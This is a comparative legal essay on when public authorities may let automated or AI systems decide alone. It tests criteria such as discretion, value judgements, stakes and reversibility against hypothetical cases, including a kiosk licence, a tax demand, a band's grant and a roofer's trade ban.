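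Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, compares the answers and reports that a German court would find the refusal unlawful because the decision required discretion. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer in fact assumed the opposite. Still, the bonus is hard to classify. As Conticelli points out, if the programme has a fixed budget, meeting the criteria may not be enough, and somebody has to choose among the eligible restaurants.

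### The kiosk licence

In one hypothetical case, Ms Tramp wants to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. The local authority uses an AI system that takes into account population density, traffic, the local economy and her personal and professional circumstances, and the system recommends against a licence. The authority refuses the licence, saying only that it "would be contrary to the public interest", and won't let her examine the program.

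Zußner and Wang (2026), in *Case 2*, and most of the other experts focus on the missing reasons and on access to the program. Only the German answer depends on discretion. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer hold that § 35a forbids the refusal because the algorithm weighed factors against each other.

They treat the refusal as fully automated, although the authority issued it and the program only gave an opinion. This fits the view that a decision is still automated if an official signs it without thinking, but they don't argue for that view. They also infer discretion from what the program did, without asking whether the statute says "may". Judging whether a kiosk harms "the public interest" takes weighing too, but German doctrine normally treats such a phrase as a vague legal term rather than a grant of discretion. If weighing alone brought a decision under § 35a, the rule would also protect the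 indebted roofer from an automated trade ban.

Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer then solve the case again on the assumption that the law allows automated discretion, as Bavaria's now does. The authority would have to find out why the algorithm decided as it did and tell the court. Source code wouldn't be enough, because few people can read it. An official's explanation would help only if it gave the true reasons. If the system was too opaque for anyone to find those reasons, the court would order a new decision and forbid the authority to use the system to make it.

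This would answer the Bavarian administrative judges' question about what they should review, and spare the village brass band a second refusal from the same model. But it would rule out most uses of language models for discretionary decisions, because a model's true reasons are so hard to establish.

Elsewhere, Ms Tramp's position varies a good deal:

| | If the authority gave no proper reasons | Access to the program |
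|---|---|---|
| Austria | the refusal is unlawful, and the court decides on the licence itself | she must learn the decisive factors but doesn't need the source code |
| Italy | the authority may explain later, but a court can still annul the refusal, especially if the new reasons differ from the original ones | yes, including the source code, even if a company wants to keep it secret |
| Netherlands | the court would probably annul the refusal, but could leave its effects in place once the authority adds reasons | the data entered for her case, and more if she asks in time and explains why |
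| United States | officials can't add human reasons during the trial | probably very little if a private company wrote the program |

The Spanish answer describes a dispute about Bosco, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity. A transparency council and two courts had refused to release its source code. *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026) reports that the Spanish Supreme Court granted access in September 2025.

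### The unexplained tax demand

Mrs Lupin receives a demand for additional income tax for 2022 and a penalty for alleged fraud. A data-mining system produced the demand, and the tax authority can't explain it. Her income and tax were the same as in the previous year.

How much tax the taxpayer owes is a rule-bound question, and a wrong answer harms her. Zußner and Wang (2026), in *Case 5*, and most of the other experts think she could get the demand annulled. In Germany, the lack of discretion helps her only after the mistake, because the court can then calculate the correct tax itself. The system's warning has no value as evidence for the fraud charge.

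Two of the answers contain alternatives to the discretion test. The Chinese test depends on how the decision affects the person. Xixin Wang reports that Chinese law doesn't let an authority base a burdensome decision purely on technology, without human oversight. He compares this to traffic cameras, whose recordings somebody must check before an authority may use them to punish a driver. Katrin Nyman-Metcalf cites an Estonian civil procedure rule that allows automated payment orders only if the system itself can verify the conditions.

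### Whether the split is out of date

Conticelli finds that most of the systems reserve full automation for decisions without discretion, yet discretion decided few of the experts' answers. Discretion rarely mattered because a refusal without reasons is unlawful almost everywhere, so most experts could answer on that ground without asking whether a machine was allowed to choose. The cases would have tested the distinction between rule-bound and discretionary decisions better if the machine had given good reasons.

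Ferrari Zumbini concludes that the split between bound and discretionary decisions is "no longer adequate" because authorities increasingly exercise discretion in advance, when they design the algorithm. She is right about discretion in advance, which French universities exercise when they set the weights in their admissions software. She proposes dividing decisions into human, automated and hybrid ones instead. But this division describes how an authority made a decision, and she doesn't offer it as a rule about what authorities may automate, so lawmakers who want to limit automation still need a criterion.

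The table applies each available criterion separately to the decision on the brass band's application for 3,000 euros, which is discretionary, and to the closure of the roofer's firm, which is rule-bound.

| May a machine decide alone? | The band's grant | Closing the roofer's firm |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | no | yes, if a legal provision allows it |
| Value judgements | no | no |
| Correlations | only forecasts, not the choice between bands | the forecast, perhaps, under strict conditions |
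| Type of algorithm | yes, with a fixed points scheme | yes, with a fixed formula |
| Direction | it may pay but not refuse | no |
| Stakes | yes | no |
| Reversibility | mostly yes | no |

### Value judgements

Agustí Cerrillo-i-Martínez, who wrote the Spanish answer to *Case 1*, describes regional rules that nearly close the German gap. Andalusia allows authorities to automate calculations and mechanical checks of requirements, but not value judgements. Aragon excludes decisions that need subjective criteria. Under either rule, a human would have to decide whether the roofer is reliable.

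However, these rules have the same problem as the French Senate's proposal, because hardly any condition is completely free of judgement. The Tallinn Administrative Court gave a practical answer in 2022, when it ruled on complaints about the automated handling of notices to fell trees. The system checked whether a notice complied with the rules and passed problem cases to an official. The court accepted this, but added that people would win if they showed that the system had failed to recognise a case that needed the full procedure. An authority can therefore automate the plain cases, but it bears the risk if the system wrongly treats a case as plain.

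This approach would help the retired cook with her back pay if she notices the mistake. It doesn't help the band, because choosing between bands is always a value judgement. A ban on automating such judgements therefore shares a fault with the discretion test, since both keep machines from making choices where a poor decision would do little harm.

Cerrillo-i-Martínez wants authorities to consider the quality of the data, the abilities that a good decision requires, the state of the technology, and whether the people affected can understand the explanation, as well as the type of decision. These are sensible questions for an authority planning a system. They are less useful as a legal limit, because they don't settle what happens when the data are good but the explanation is poor.

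### Correlations

Covilla would allow AI in discretionary decisions that rest on correlations, under conditions that depend on the decision's effect on the person. The instrument fund's past applications may help a model predict which bands will still be teaching children in five years. But they don't show whether teaching children matters more than keeping a village's only band alive, so an official could use the model's forecast but would make the choice.

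The roofer's case shows why Covilla's proposal needs the condition about effects. The proposal concerns discretionary decisions, but whether a trader will keep up his instalments is the kind of question that correlations can help answer. Without the condition, the same reasoning would let the machine make the more damaging decision.

A correlation describes traders who resemble the roofer, but he may be different. Covilla's side can fairly reply that officials also judge him by their experience of similar traders, and that a tested statistic may be more accurate. But the office's records show only what happened to traders who stayed in business, not whether the traders it banned would have paid, so a model trained on them can't learn which bans were unnecessary.

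### Stage and type of algorithm

In a book edited by Hofmann and Pflücke (2024), the Spanish lawyer Oriol Mir treats discretion as one of four relevant distinctions. The other three are the stage at which an authority uses the algorithm and its influence on the final decision, the type of algorithm, and whether the decision is favourable.

A test based on the stage alone would let a model summarise both the band's application and the roofer's file, with an official deciding on both. Ms Tramp's case shows why this test is weak, because the program gave only an opinion and still settled the result. Mir's reference to influence answers this objection in principle, but someone has to measure the influence.

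Nearly all the experts who answered the bonus case thought that the type of algorithm makes no difference to the applicant's rights. Parona disagrees about the remedy, arguing that if a rule-based program refused the bonus, a court could work out which requirement was missing and perhaps order the payment. Maximilien Lanna, the French expert, would allow learning systems that nobody can explain to be used only to support decisions.

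A limit based on the type of algorithm would allow a fixed points scheme to distribute grants, but it would also allow a program to close every firm with more than 30,000 euros of tax debt, whatever the firm's size. Supporters of this limit can answer that such a formula is easier to challenge and correct than a language model, but that doesn't make it suitable for judging the roofer.

### Favourable and unfavourable decisions

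Mir argues that procedural safeguards matter most when an automated decision is unfavourable. According to De Bellis, Mir relies on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees a hearing only before a measure that would adversely affect someone. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about the automated analysis of communications data, the Court of Justice similarly required an individual re-examination "by non-automated means" before an authority takes a measure against a person.

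Under this test, a machine could pay the band but not refuse it, and could clear the roofer but not close his firm. The discretion test would instead allow a machine to close the firm but not to pay the band.

The test needs a definition of "unfavourable", because it isn't obvious whether rejecting an application counts. German courts don't require a hearing before an authority rejects an application, because the applicant has no existing right that the rejection could take away. Most German scholars disagree. If lawmakers adopted the courts' view, a machine could refuse the band after all.

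The instrument fund also shows the most serious problem with the test. If the fund's money is limited, 3,000 euros for one band is 3,000 euros less for the others. Paying the first applicants automatically could leave nothing for those whose files wait for an official. Clearing the roofer may also harm his two employees, who may go on working without insurance contributions. Lawmakers could restrict automatic approval to decisions that take nothing from anyone else, much as Baden-Württemberg's bill does with its condition about other people's rights. That would allow automatic approval for a heating allowance that everyone who qualifies receives, but not for the instrument fund.

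If the machine approves every application it can, officials will know that it did not approve any of the files they receive, and may read them less generously. To counter this, the authority could include some unmarked files that the machine would have approved.

### Stakes

A test based on how much a decision matters to the person affected would let a machine decide on the band's grant but leave the decision about the roofer's firm to a human. The discretion test gives the opposite result in both cases.

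The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies a version of this idea. It lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, such as assessing who is eligible for essential public benefits, and imposes strict duties on them. Parona doubts that the systems in *Case 1*, *Case 2* and *Case 5* would be on the list. He doesn't regard the bonus as an essential benefit or the kiosk system as high-risk, and he thinks the tax system probably falls under an exception for detecting financial fraud. The tax system may therefore escape these duties even though it accuses Mrs Lupin of fraud, which is a serious matter for her. A list is easy to apply, but it doesn't protect people its drafters failed to consider.

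Judging the stakes case by case has its own problems. A heating allowance of 400 euros may matter more to the cook than 3,000 euros does to a band with other sources of money. Some high-stakes decisions also suit machines well. The cook depends on her pension, but if her contribution record is undisputed, calculating the pension is arithmetic, and a clerk is more likely than a program to make a mistake. Banning the automation of all important decisions would therefore make her pension less reliable.

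The best reply is to let the stakes determine the safeguards, as the US memorandum of 2025 does. An authority could then calculate pensions automatically as long as it tested the program and let pensioners reach a person. But such a rule no longer determines which decisions a human must make. In the roofer's case, lawmakers would have to add that testing cannot make it safe to automate the assessment of a trader's character, and the rule would again depend on whether a decision requires judgement.

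### Reversibility

Some writers look at whether people can undo the consequences of automation. Láncos (2026), in *Digitalisation of Public Administration in Europe*, structures her analysis around inclusion, openness and reversibility. She calls these Collingridge qualities, after David Collingridge, who described in 1980 how hard it becomes to change a technology once society depends on it. A trade office that has let its experienced staff go can't easily return to human decisions, even if people can challenge each automated decision.

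For single decisions, the idea favours automation where an authority can easily repair a mistake. If the fund wrongly refuses the band, it can pay next month, provided it has kept some money back. But if an authority wrongly closes the roofer's firm, his customers go elsewhere and his employees find other jobs, and a court victory two years later won't bring them back.

An authority or a court can reverse almost any decision on paper, though, so an authority could describe nearly all its decisions as reversible. The test has to be about what happens to the person in the meantime and whether they are likely to notice the mistake. The cook's neighbour, for example, probably wouldn't.

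Lawmakers can't make it easier to judge a trader, but they can make a decision more reversible. They could have an automated trade ban take effect only after the time for an objection has passed, and let an objection cancel it, as under Austria's new law. The roofer could then keep his firm open while an official read his file. But a trade ban is meant to protect other people from the trader, and if the machine was right about him, the delay would harm his employees.
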